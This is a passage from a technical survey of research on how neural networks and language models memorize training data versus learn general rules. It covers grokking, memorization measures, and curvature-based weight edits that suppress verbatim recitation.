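Qiu and colleagues use a more elaborate version for text, where tokens depend on each other and the loss has no upper limit. They trained models to predict web text one character at a time. Guessing evenly among the 96 possible characters would give a loss of 6.58 bits per character. With 2 billion characters of training data, the guaranteed loss fell from 2.18 to 1.99 bits per character as the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters. For a 247-million-parameter model trained on 20 characters per parameter, the guaranteed gap between training loss and loss on new text was about 0.38 bits per character. Guarantees based on rounding the weights to 4 bits got worse as the models grew, even when the researchers assumed that rounding did not worsen predictions.

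These guarantees concern averages, so a model can meet them and still store some text word for word. A book that takes 300,000 bits to store would add about 0.00006 bits per character to the description, averaged over the training data of the 247-million-parameter model.

Qiu and colleagues also trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. The training loss kept falling with each pass, but the code grew so much that the guarantee was strongest after about one pass and then steadily weakened. They interpret the growth as memorization. The code length shows that information is building up, which the number of parameters can't show because it stays the same. But the code can only grow, so if the model forgets something it learned early in training, the bits used to learn it remain in the total.

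### Structure depends on computing power

Finzi and colleagues turn description length into a measure of the data itself. They consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T, and choose the one that makes the two-part code shortest:

P* = the program that minimizes |P| + E[−log₂ P(X)]

The length of the chosen program, |P*|, is the epiplexity of the data. It measures the structure that an observer with that much computing power can find. The second part, E[−log₂ P*(X)], is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what looks random to that observer. Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks of various sizes and estimate their description lengths with prequential or requential coding.

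The time limit matters because a short program can produce data that looks random. A pseudorandom generator can turn a secret 256-bit seed into a million bits. An observer with unlimited computing power could try every seed and describe the output in little more than 256 bits. An observer with realistic computing power can't distinguish a good generator's output from coin flips, so for that observer the output has nearly a million bits of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues prove a general version of this, assuming, as most cryptography does, that secure generators exist.

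Experiments with cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that change step by step according to a simple rule, showed similar differences. Language models were trained to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps. With rule 15, the loss fell quickly and there was little structure or randomness to measure. With rule 30, the models made no progress, so the outcome was effectively random to them. Rule 54 produced a mixture of structure and randomness, and the models kept finding more structure as training went on.

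More computing power can also reduce the amount of structure a model learns. In another experiment with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues compared models that predicted the final row directly with models that could work through the intermediate steps. At first, the direct models did better and their epiplexity rose, probably because they were learning which patterns tend to form and how they collide. Beyond a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step models suddenly did better and the epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly. A long description of what a model has learned can therefore mean that the model didn't have enough computation to use a shorter one.

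Finzi and colleagues trained models with up to 160 million parameters on web text, chess games and small images. The text had the most epiplexity and the images had the least, although the images contained the most total information. Structure was a tiny fraction of the total for all three. In the images, more than 99% of the information was random detail, such as the exact brightness of each pixel. Qiu and colleagues later found the same order for text and images, using 5 billion tokens of each. They also found very little structure in random strings and in endlessly repeating strings.

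Finzi and colleagues also used published measurements of how loss falls with more data to estimate epiplexity for much larger datasets. With unlimited computing power, their formula makes epiplexity proportional to D¹⁻ᵝ, where D is the number of tokens and β describes how quickly the loss falls. With an illustrative β of 0.3, doubling the data would increase epiplexity by about 62%. By the test from modular division, natural text therefore falls between a table, whose code would double, and a single rule, whose code would stay the same. There is more to learn from a larger dataset, but less per token.

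Epiplexity measures the amount of structure, not its usefulness. When Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games with the final position placed before the moves, the models learned more structure than with the usual order, and later became better at judging positions. But *Compositional Objectives* (Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian, 2026) constructs two representations of the same images with identical scores on an approximate measure of epiplexity, even though one allows perfect classification of the images and the other allows no better than chance.

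### Facts that count as structure

Description length identifies what is worth putting in the model, whether that is a rule or stored text. Suppose a book takes 300,000 bits to encode. If it appears once in a dataset, moving it from the data part of the code to the model part saves nothing. If it appears 100 times, encoding each copy separately takes 30 million bits, while storing the book once in the model takes 300,000 bits plus a short signal for each copy. The shortest two-part code then has the whole book in the model part, where it counts as structure alongside grammar and arithmetic.

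The same is true of any widely repeated fact. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* divides the information in a model's weights more finely, into information about the rules that govern the world, about individual facts that the rules don't explain, and about which facts happened to appear in the training data. The first two parts are about the world, and only the third is specific to the training sample. A measure such as epiplexity gives one number for everything worth keeping, so it can't show how much of that consists of rules.

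Researchers can separate stored facts from learned rules in a controlled experiment by varying the data. If they double the number of invented people in a dataset, the bits needed for the people's birth dates should double, while the bits needed for the grammar of the biographies should hardly change. With ordinary web text, nobody knows how many distinct facts and rules each new batch adds.

### Whether a student keeps rare passages

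Requential coding may also miss text that the teacher has stored. The code reproduces the student exactly, but Qiu and colleagues describe the student as a lossy copy of the teacher. The student learns only from text that the teacher is likely to generate, so its training may never include a passage that the teacher can reproduce only after an unusual prompt.

Suppose a teacher reproduces a passage only when it follows 20 particular tokens, and that those tokens take 3 bits each to encode. The probability that this sequence starts at any given position in the teacher's own text is 2⁻⁶⁰, so the chance that it appears even once in 2 billion tokens of training text is less than one in 500 million. The student would almost certainly fail to learn the passage. This failure would barely affect the divergence, which weights each difference by how often the teacher generates the text in question.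 The student would be much more likely to learn passages that the teacher produces often, such as famous quotations.

One technique for shortening the code makes rare passages more likely to disappear. From time to time, the researchers replace the teacher with a copy of the student and train that copy on new real data until its loss recovers. Anything the student had missed is then missing from the teacher too, unless it comes up again in the new data. A prequential code avoids this problem because the receiver repeats the original training exactly and gets the original model with everything it has stored. But that code is long because it contains all the training texts.

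Qiu and colleagues compared student and teacher models by loss and divergence, but didn't test whether they reproduce the same passages. Their figure of about 1 bit per parameter is therefore an upper limit on the information needed to build a model that predicts about as well as the teacher. The teacher could hold more information than that in rarely used passages, and only extraction tests on both models would show whether the student retained them.

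## When training leads to storing and when to general rules

A code length can show how much information training has put into a model, but not why training stored some things one by one and found a general rule for others. To study why, researchers have trained many networks, most of them much smaller than a commercial language model, under controlled conditions.

### Networks that can fit noise

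A neural network that can memorize arbitrary data can still do well on new data, contrary to what learning theorists long expected. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They gave every training image in CIFAR-10 a random label. A network with 1.65 million parameters learned all 50,000 labels but scored 9.8% on new images, which is chance for ten categories. Trained on the true labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training images, and it scored 85.8% on new ones. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger network learned 95.2% of the random labels without any adjustment to the training settings.

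The network, its size and the training algorithm were the same with true and random labels, so they can't by themselves determine whether training leads to storage or a general rule. A network's ability to store its training data is also not evidence that it did so. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this result was a problem for the classical account. According to that account, a model generalizes well because training effectively chooses among a limited set of simple functions, so the networks should have failed to fit random labels.

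One reason networks find rules may be that rules are faster to learn. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes research in which networks learned structure shared by many examples faster than isolated facts. Every example that follows a rule pushes the weights in a similar direction, while only one example pushes them toward an isolated fact.

### A table and a rule in the same network

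In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found that a network can learn a general rule long after it has learned to answer its training problems. They trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, on half of the division table modulo 97. It answered the training problems almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. It showed hardly any sign of solving the other half until about 100,000 steps, and needed close to a million to master it.

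Networks trained on the formula x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 failed to generalize within the training time allowed, even with 95% of the table to learn from. The formula is a very short description of all the answers, but the networks stored the answers as if they were random.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network that groks has learned. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. The network had learned to treat addition as rotation. On a clock with 113 hours, one can add 100 and 50 by turning the hand 100 hours and then another 50, which leaves it at 37. The network does this in four steps:

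1. It converts each input a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency.
2. It combines the two inputs with standard identities, such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 if c is correct.
4. It adds up these scores for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and picks the answer with the highest total.

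A single frequency would hardly separate the right answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.99.

Because the rule uses only five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could separate it from stored answers, whose effect should be spread over all frequencies. Removing those five from the finished network's output reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others cut its loss by 70%.

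They then made the same cuts in earlier versions of the network. For about the first 1,400 epochs, or passes through the training data, the network learned the training sums without using the five frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, it relied on them more and more, although its loss on both training sums and new sums barely changed. The stored answers faded and performance on new sums improved sharply only after that. For thousands of epochs, the network therefore contained both stored answers and a developing rule, but the rule could not have been detected from the network's answers alone.

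Nanda and colleagues attribute the loss of the table to weight decay, because the rule does the same job with smaller weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, reports that this account correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has found the rule goes back to memorizing when it trains further on too little data. But weight decay can't be the full explanation. Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked only with weight decay or some other restraint on the weights, while the network in Power and colleagues' million-step example grokked with neither.

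The separation worked because Nanda and colleagues had already identified the rule, which took a lot of manual analysis of a tiny network with one task. Nobody has a comparable description of everything a language model has learned.

### The time to memorize and the time to generalize

Some networks learn a general rule without storing their training data first. Song and Ye measured a memorization time and a generalization time for models of many sizes, to predict when a network will grok and when it will generalize immediately. The memorization time is the number of epochs a model needs to learn random labels that carry as much information as the answers in the division training set. The generalization time is the number of epochs it needs to reach 99% accuracy on division problems it hasn't seen.

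The memorization time depended almost entirely on f, the fraction of the model's capacity that the data would fill:

memorization time ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.1 f) epochs

Memorizing data that would fill half of a model's capacity takes about 3,100 epochs. In a model five times as large, the same data fills a tenth of the capacity, and memorizing it takes about 37 epochs. Generalization speeds up much less with size. By Song and Ye's fitted formula, the larger model learns the general rule only about six times faster.

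The smallest models could learn neither the table nor the rule. Somewhat larger ones generalized faster than they memorized, and their accuracy on new problems rose along with their accuracy on the training problems. Still larger models memorized faster than they generalized, and they grokked, meaning that their accuracy on new problems rose long after they had fit the training problems.

The model size at which the two times cross was a good guide to where grokking began. Song and Ye counted a size as grokking consistently if all ten runs mastered the training problems before the new ones. Across ten primes from 97 to 139, the predicted and actual starting sizes fell in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.99. The crossing was a better predictor than capacity alone, but it consistently overestimated the sizes. Grokking typically began in models about a third smaller than predicted.

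This evidence has some weaknesses. The generalization time and the delay come from the same training runs, so some of the agreement is built in. Near the starting sizes, the shortest delays were often only a few epochs, a much milder effect than Power and colleagues saw. When Song and Ye varied the weight decay, they could locate both the crossing and the start of grokking in only 19 of 42 cases, and the correlation fell to 0.81.

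The number of problems in a table grows roughly with the square of the prime, so only a larger model can memorize them quickly, but a larger model also finds the rule faster. Extrapolating the formulas from primes up to 139, Song and Ye predicted that for primes above about 168 (with a statistical uncertainty of 149 to 193), memorizing would never be faster than finding the rule, so no model of any size would grok consistently.

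When they trained models on larger primes, they still found five cases of consistent grokking, at 173, 181 and 191. They found none at 193, 197 or 199 in the sizes they tried. Individual runs could still be slow to generalize, as 30 of 190 were at 199. The prediction was right about the trend but only approximately right about the limit.

### Room to spare

Song and Ye's smaller models show that a model can generalize while it still has space to store its examples. For the prime 107, the training answers would fill the capacity of a model with about 49,000 parameters. With 137,000 parameters, nearly three times as many, at least one run in ten still learned division without first memorizing the training set. The capacity experiments of Morris and colleagues suggest that a model starts to generalize when it runs out of space, but these results show that this isn't a general law.

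Song and Ye measured capacity with the same weight decay and dropout, so the models could have stored the answers under those conditions. The models found the rule first because it was quicker to learn. A lack of capacity can still force a model to stop storing individual texts, and may well do so on web-scale data.

### Why rare cases need storing

Unlike modular division, where one rule covers every problem, photographs and language include many cases that no rule covers. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) argues that a model has to memorize some of these cases to reach the best possible accuracy. He treats data as a mixture of many subgroups, such as different species of birds photographed from different angles. A few subgroups are common, but a large share of the data comes from rare ones, each of which may appear only once in the training set.

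Suppose a training set of 1,000 photographs includes 100 species that appear once each, and that a model can name a species only if it has stored an example of it. Fifty of these species each account for 0.1% of all photographs, and the other fifty each account for one in a million. Storing the first fifty improves accuracy on new photographs by 50 × 0.1%, or 5 percentage points, while storing the others adds almost nothing. But a single photograph doesn't show how common its species is, so only storing all 100 guarantees the full 5 points.

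Feldman makes a similar calculation for 50,000 training examples from 50,000 subgroups, where the second most common subgroup is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subgroup. With ten equally common categories, an algorithm that doesn't fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible algorithm, which gets about 15% wrong. The argument also applies to some mislabeled examples, because storing a label is the best choice when it is more likely to be right than wrong and nothing else in the data helps to check it.

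In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested this theory by removing images from training sets. They trained thousands of classifiers on random 70% subsets of the images. An image's memorization score was how much more often classifiers labeled it correctly when it was in their training data than when it wasn't. About 32% of the images in ImageNet scored at least 0.3. Removing all of these reduced accuracy on new images by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of randomly chosen images reduced it by 2.6 points.

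The effect was clearer in CIFAR-100, where Feldman and Zhang looked for memorized training images that greatly improved the prediction for a particular test image. They found 1,015 such pairs of training and test images. The pairs involved 888 different test images, 774 of which depended strongly on only one training image. When they removed the training images in these pairs, accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72% to 45%. This explained nearly all of the drop in overall accuracy, from 76.1% to 73.5%.

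Some of the benefit came from near-duplicates, which are common in CIFAR-100. Recognizing almost the same photograph is a weak form of generalization. But more than 80% of the effects were too small to fit that explanation. In most of those pairs, the two images looked very similar but didn't come from the same set of photographs.

### When irrelevant details have to be stored

In Feldman's theory, a model has to store the labels of rare examples, but not necessarily anything else about them. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) proved that for some problems a model must also store details irrelevant to the task.

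In one of these problems, the learner has to say which group an example belongs to. Suppose each example is a list of 10,000 yes-or-no features. A few hundred have the same value throughout a group, and the rest are random. The learner can see which features stay the same if it has many examples from a group, but if it has only one, it has to keep a large part of the whole list to recognize other members.

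Another problem is a simplified version of language modeling. Each group has its own string of d random bits. The learner sees the start of the string, cut off at a random point, and is later asked for the next bit after some other starting portion. It doesn't know in advance which bit the question will be about. In the simplest version, a learner whose error rate is within a small ε of the lowest possible must store at least

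(d + 1)/2 × (1 − h(2ε)) bits

where h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x). For a string of 1,000 bits and an ε of 1%, this is about 430 bits, out of the roughly 500 that the learner sees on average. If the training strings contain random errors, the learner has to store those too, because it can't tell them from correct bits.

The theorem applies to every learning algorithm, so a better training method can't avoid the problem. But it assumes that the groups are independent of each other and that many of them appear only once, and real text satisfies these conditions only loosely. A model can store less, but its predictions will then be less accurate. Large language models don't have room for most details of every rare document, so if web text resembles the problems the theorem covers, they must predict rare cases less well than their training data would allow.

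A learner needs to store fewer irrelevant details as it sees more examples from the same group. In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) calculated how quickly this happens. For one type of problem, ten examples reduce the necessary storage to roughly a tenth. For the problem with fixed and random features, each additional example reduces it to about a quarter. The examples have to be different, because extra copies of one text don't show which of its details matter.

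### Training with and without a document

Feldman and Zhang's memorization score also works for text. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the counterfactual memorization of a document x as

mem(x) = average accuracy on x after training with x − average accuracy on x after training without x

Accuracy here is the share of the document's tokens for which the model's top prediction is correct. The averages are necessary because chance differences between training runs would hide the effect of a single document. For each of three text collections, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Each document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300, so the same 400 models could be used to score every document.

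The table shows four examples from a collection of news websites.

| Document | Counterfactual memorization |
|---|---|
| Report printed entirely in capital letters | 0.65 |
| Soup recipe with a list of ingredients | 0.58 |
| News story about a suspended student | 0.28 |
| Stock-options article written from a template | 0.04 |

Unusual text, such as tables, lists and passages in several languages, generally scored highest, followed by reports of particular events. Templates scored low because models could predict them well without having seen the particular document. Some badly formatted or foreign-language documents also scored low, but because they were so hard that models learned little even from training on them. A low score therefore doesn't show that a model has learned a general rule.

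Counterfactual memorization measures what one document contributed to a model, so it can miss text that the model learned from many sources. Documents with more near-duplicates tended to have lower scores, whereas extraction tests find more memorization in repeated text. If a document has ten nearly identical copies, about 92% of the models that lack one of them will have trained on at least one of the others. A famous passage from *Harry Potter* could therefore get a score near zero even if every model recited it.

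Zhang and colleagues also checked whether memorized documents helped models predict unseen ones. The largest effects were between almost identical articles, followed by different reports of the same event. Documents with scores above 0.4 tended to help less than those with somewhat lower scores. They suggest that many of these high-scoring documents are low-quality text with no useful information. If so, they are like the one-in-a-million birds in Feldman's argument, which a model stores without any real benefit.

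These models had only 112 million parameters and went through their training data 60 times. They began to overfit after about five passes, so the scores are probably higher than they would be for a model that sees most documents once.

Training 400 versions of a large language model would take far too much computation, so later work has looked for methods that need less. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids retraining by comparing the loss on a training text with the loss on unseen texts that are about equally frequent. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) proposes another such method. *TRAP* (2026) shows that a single pair of models, trained on a random split of the data, gives an estimate that is correct on average but noisy for any one document.

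The matched *Hubble* models allow a direct comparison at 8 billion parameters, but only for the texts that the researchers inserted.

### Why the two are not shares of a whole

A model can do more memorizing or more learning without doing less of the other, so it can't be neatly described as, for example, 30% memorized and 70% learned. In their random-label experiments, Zhang and colleagues also tested replacing only some of the labels. The networks memorized every wrong label and still learned from the true ones. Their accuracy on new images declined steadily as the share of random labels rose, and it reached chance only when all the labels were random.

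*Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes a similar effect called benign overfitting, in which memorized examples change a model's predictions only for inputs that closely resemble them. Memorization can still cause mistakes on those inputs. For example, when researchers alter a famous brainteaser so that the answer becomes obvious, language models often give the memorized answer to the original.

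Morris and colleagues use code lengths to split the bits a model saves on its training data into unintended memorization and generalization. The total is the saving on one particular dataset and changes during training, so it is not a fixed amount of space in the weights to be divided between the two. The same stored information can also count as both. If a model has stored the name of a rare bird from a single photograph, this counts as memorization when the model is compared with models that never saw the photograph. It also counts as generalization when the model uses it to name the bird in a new test photograph.

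## Where stored text and general skills sit in the weights

A model that both recites passages and follows rules might use different parts of its weights for each. Researchers test this by changing some of the weights and checking what the model can still do. Merullo and colleagues chose which weights to remove by a property called loss curvature, and their edit made a model worse at recitation, factual recall and arithmetic.

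### Curvature for one text and for many

Training leaves a model near the bottom of a valley in the loss, where any small change to the weights makes predictions slightly worse. Curvature measures how steep the sides of the valley are. If the weights move a distance d in some direction, the loss rises by about

½ × h × d²

where h is the curvature in that direction. A direction is a particular combination of changes to many weights at once.

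For a single memorized text, the curvature is high in some directions because small changes to the weights in those directions ruin exact recitation. But *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer from Merullo and colleagues' company, Goodfire, points out that when the loss is averaged over many texts, directions used for recitation have lower curvature than directions used for general skills. Suppose one direction matters only for reciting one text in a sample of 1,000. If its curvature is 100 for that text and zero for the others, its average is 0.1. A direction that helps the model parse any sentence might have a curvature of only 1 for each text, but its average is also 1, ten times as high. Because different memorized texts depend on different directions, none of those directions stands out in the average.

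Low average curvature therefore marks weights that few inputs use, whatever those inputs are, so it doesn't identify particular memorized items. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), a study of image generators, measured curvature for one image at a time, by varying the image instead of the weights. Even that measurement couldn't show how many copies of a given image were in the training data.

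### How the edit works

A weight matrix with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. Its full curvature table needs a number for every pair of weights, or a trillion numbers. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC, which replaces this table with two smaller ones of a million numbers each:

A = average of a aᵀ

G = average of g gᵀ

Here a is the list of numbers that enter the matrix at one token, and g lists how much the loss would change with each number that leaves it. The product a aᵀ is a table of every entry of a multiplied by every other. Merullo and colleagues averaged these tables over about 20 million tokens of text. The edit then has four steps:

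1. Find the main patterns (eigenvectors) in both tables. Each input pattern vⱼ has a strength μⱼ, which is high if the pattern is strong in the inputs. Each output pattern uᵢ has a strength λᵢ, which is high if the loss depends strongly on it.
2. Rewrite the weight matrix W as a sum of components Cᵢⱼ uᵢ vⱼᵀ, each of which links one input pattern to one output pattern. The coefficient Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀ W vⱼ is the strength of the link.
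3. Rank the components by their curvature, λᵢ × μⱼ.
4. Keep the highest-ranked components until they account for 60% of the total curvature, and set the others to zero.

Merullo and colleagues edited OLMo-2 7B, which has 32 layers. In each of layers 23, 24 and 25, they changed two matrices in the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The edit itself doesn't require a list of memorized passages, but they used one to choose the layers and the 60% threshold.

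The ranking ignores the size of Cᵢⱼ. By the formula for curvature, removing a component raises the loss by about ½ × λᵢ × μⱼ × Cᵢⱼ², so a component with a large Cᵢⱼ may still matter even in a flat direction. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, a public project to reproduce the experiment on the 1-billion-parameter model, plans to compare the original ranking with one that includes Cᵢⱼ². So far it lists the original figures as expected results and reports no results of its own.

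### Less recitation, at a cost

The main test used passages from the training data that the unedited model could recite. The researchers gave the model 64 tokens and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 48. A second test used the last eight tokens of famous quotations that the model had memorized but that the researchers hadn't used to choose their settings.

They compared the edit with two others. Balanced Subnet learns which individual weights to switch off by training on a list of passages to forget. The other, singular value decomposition (SVD), uses only the weights. It splits a matrix into parts by how strongly they amplify their inputs and removes the weakest.

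| Version of OLMo-2 7B | Training passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| SVD edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| Balanced Subnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

Perplexity is 2 raised to the average code length per token in bits. The rise from 19.0 to 22.8 therefore means that encoding ordinary text takes about a quarter of a bit more per token, which is a noticeable loss for an edit to three layers.

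The SVD edit did about as well as the curvature edit without using any data, so these results don't show that curvature is an especially good guide to memorized text. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the two rankings may partly coincide, but they didn't test this directly. Curvature had a clearer advantage in the 1-billion-parameter model, where 27.7% of quotations survived the curvature edit, compared with 39.6% for the SVD edit.

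The curvature edit also did better than the SVD edit in image classifiers that the researchers had trained with 10% random labels. After the curvature edit, the classifier reproduced only 3.5% of the wrong labels, down from 81.6%. It gave the true label for 66.5% of the mislabeled images, which it can't have learned from those images. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. With the SVD edit, the classifier gave the true label for 58.9% of the mislabeled images, and accuracy on new images rose only to 67.8%. In this case, the weights still held a general skill that the stored labels had kept the classifier from using on those images.

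After the edit, the language model could still recite some well-known text. It continued "Mr. and Mrs. Dursley, of number four," with "Privet Drive", inserted "London", and then returned to the wording of *Harry Potter*. It also produced the next words of the preamble to the US Constitution. When the researchers changed where the prompt began or ended, the average stretch of recited text doubled from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They don't claim to have erased any passage, and they expect further training could bring suppressed text back.

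### Which abilities survive

Merullo and colleagues then compared the edited model's accuracy on a range of tasks with that of the original.

| Kind of task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without a source | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Recitation | 3–16% |

The difference between the two kinds of factual question is clearest in TriviaQA, a quiz that researchers can give with or without the relevant Wikipedia page. After the model was edited, its accuracy fell from 78.0% to 64.8% without the page, but only from 76.0% to 72.0% with it. The edited model had lost some of the answers stored in its weights but could still find an answer in a text.

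The edit reduced accuracy more on rarer facts. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few points at most, while accuracy on company chief executives fell by 78%. We would expect this if the edit removes the parts of the weights that only a few texts use.

The edited model kept 95% of its average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 difficult tasks, but this average needs careful reading as a measure of logical reasoning. On three tasks that involve tracking objects as people swap them, the unedited model scored 34.8%, 20.4% and 15.2%. Guessing would give about 33%, 20% and 14%, so the edit had almost nothing to damage. Other tasks are better evidence. Accuracy on puzzles about who is lying stayed at about 82%, and accuracy on true-or-false expressions rose from 76.4% to 81.2%. However, the one improved answer that the paper prints in full reaches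 the right result through a faulty step. Scores on tasks that depend on numbers dropped sharply. Object counting fell from 62.4% to 39.6%, and arithmetic with several steps fell from 29.2% to 11.6%, well below the range the paper gives for mathematics.

Balanced Subnet did much less damage to these skills. The model kept about 90% of its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 98% of its accuracy on TriviaQA without a source. Recitation of the training passages can therefore drop to 6% while arithmetic stays mostly intact. But the change may be shallower, because the model often repeated the word "measure" when given the start of a memorized passage, and it still recited most of the quotations.

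Two later methods use flat directions to protect a model's abilities. *CrispEdit* (2026) confines changes to these directions so that new facts don't disturb existing abilities. *CurvDelta* (2026) does the same for learning and unlearning, and derives a limit on the damage that depends on both the curvature and the size of the change. These results are consistent with the losses in arithmetic. A small change in a flat direction does little harm on average, but Merullo and colleagues set every low-ranked component to zero. An average over ordinary text can also hide severe damage to a skill that is rarely used in that text.

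### Stored sums or delicate machinery

In one GSM8K problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original and edited models wrote the same solution up to the final addition. They calculated that Charleston has 80 sheep and Toulouse has 160, then wrote the total as 20 + 80 + 160. The original model correctly answered 260, but the edited model answered 220.

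The edit left the plan and both multiplications intact and damaged only the last addition. Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations for errors like this. The model may have memorized sums as if they were short texts, or it may calculate them with precise machinery used only for arithmetic.

A 7-billion-parameter model has enough room to memorize the sum of every pair of whole numbers below 1,000. There are a million ordered pairs, and each sum takes about 11 bits, so a full table needs about 11 million bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, that is less than 0.05% of the model's capacity. Researchers therefore can't tell from capacity alone whether a model stores sums or calculates them, and have to look at how it adds.

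Evidence from inside other models mostly favors general skills over stored text. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* found that four models, including Llama 3 8B and 70B, do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late layer were enough to account for most correct answers. The study matched 91% of the most important neurons to a simple numerical pattern, such as an answer between 150 and 180. Each pattern covers many calculations, so these neurons are not a table of answers. For each of the four arithmetic operations, roughly 45% of the important neurons were not important for the other three.

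Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described a more orderly method. They gave models every addition problem using two numbers from 0 to 99. According to a summary by IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, the models represented each number by its position in several repeating cycles, plus a value that changes steadily with its size. A cycle of length 10 gives the last digit, and a cycle of length 2 distinguishes odd from even. Adding a number then means moving the right distance around each cycle, much as in the small networks that learned modular addition.

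Feucht, Haklay, Merullo and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B uses one such mechanism for several tasks. Asked which month is six months after August, the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and only later converts 14 to February. The same 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer, help compute sums, months, weekdays and hours. These neurons form separate groups for cycles of different lengths.

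To check this, the researchers copied part of the model's internal state from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, which made the model answer "February". They also copied from questions about months into sums. When the model had answered the month question wrongly, such as twenty months after October, this revealed the correct sum in 63% of cases. So the model often adds correctly but fails to convert the sum into a month.

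Errors can also follow the structure of a calculation. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) gave the model Qwen3-4B sums of three ten-digit numbers and found that its mistakes cluster where it miscalculates the carry from one column to the next. The mistake in the sheep problem is different, because a carry that is off by one would have given 160, 250, 270 or 360. The wrong answer, 220, matches the correct answer, 260, in cycles of length 2, 5, 10 and 20 and differs only in longer ones. That would fit damage to part of the machinery, but this is only one example. All three numbers in the sum are also multiples of 20, so it is not surprising that the wrong total is one too.

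Machinery of this kind would have low average curvature even if it worked for every possible sum, because most text contains no sums. The same weights would rank higher in a sample with more mathematics. So arithmetic's dependence on flat directions is weak evidence that models memorize sums. But the detailed studies of addition did not use OLMo-2, the model that Merullo and colleagues edited, and the team says it can only speculate about which kind of structure it removed.

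### Whether a memorized passage has a location

The curvature edit affects thousands of passages at once. Other researchers have asked whether text from particular passages sits in particular weights.

*Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) examined GPT-Neo 125M, a small 12-layer model, and found 442 paragraphs that it could complete exactly for 50 tokens. These completions depended on weights spread over many layers, but the lower layers mattered more than they did for other text. The researchers then trained the model further to stop reciting memorized paragraphs without changing its other output. Changing only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients worked at least as well as changing all of them, but changing a random 0.1% failed.

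One attention head, a component that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, focuses mainly on rare, distinctive words. In one paragraph, replacing one such word, "email", with a random token shortened the correct continuation by 45 tokens, even though the word came about 20 tokens before the continuation began.

In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) were less hopeful about isolating memorized text. They continued training pairs of Pythia models in the same way, except that one model in each pair also saw a set of new passages many times. In a pair of 160-million-parameter models, the one that had never seen the passages correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens the other had memorized.

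For the remaining tokens, the researchers copied internal states from the model that had memorized the passages into the one that hadn't. The copied states could produce the next one or two memorized tokens but not a whole passage. In most layers, more than half of the successful transfers still worked when the second model used its own weights for the following step. A model therefore seems to recite partly with the same weights it uses for ordinary text, and no single internal state contains the passage. Huang and colleagues also found that altered prompts could still recover a passage after some unlearning methods. They conclude that suppressing memorized text without harming a model will be very difficult.

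More recent results complicate that conclusion. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each parameter of several Pythia models contributed to learning particular passages. The contributions were spread across the model but peaked in the lower layers. The researchers then set the most influential parameters outside the embedding table to zero. In the 1-billion-parameter model, zeroing at most one parameter in 50,000 stopped it from reciting any of the sampled passages, while its loss on the comparison texts rose by less than 0.1. In models up to that size, disabling a single attention head was enough to stop the recitation.

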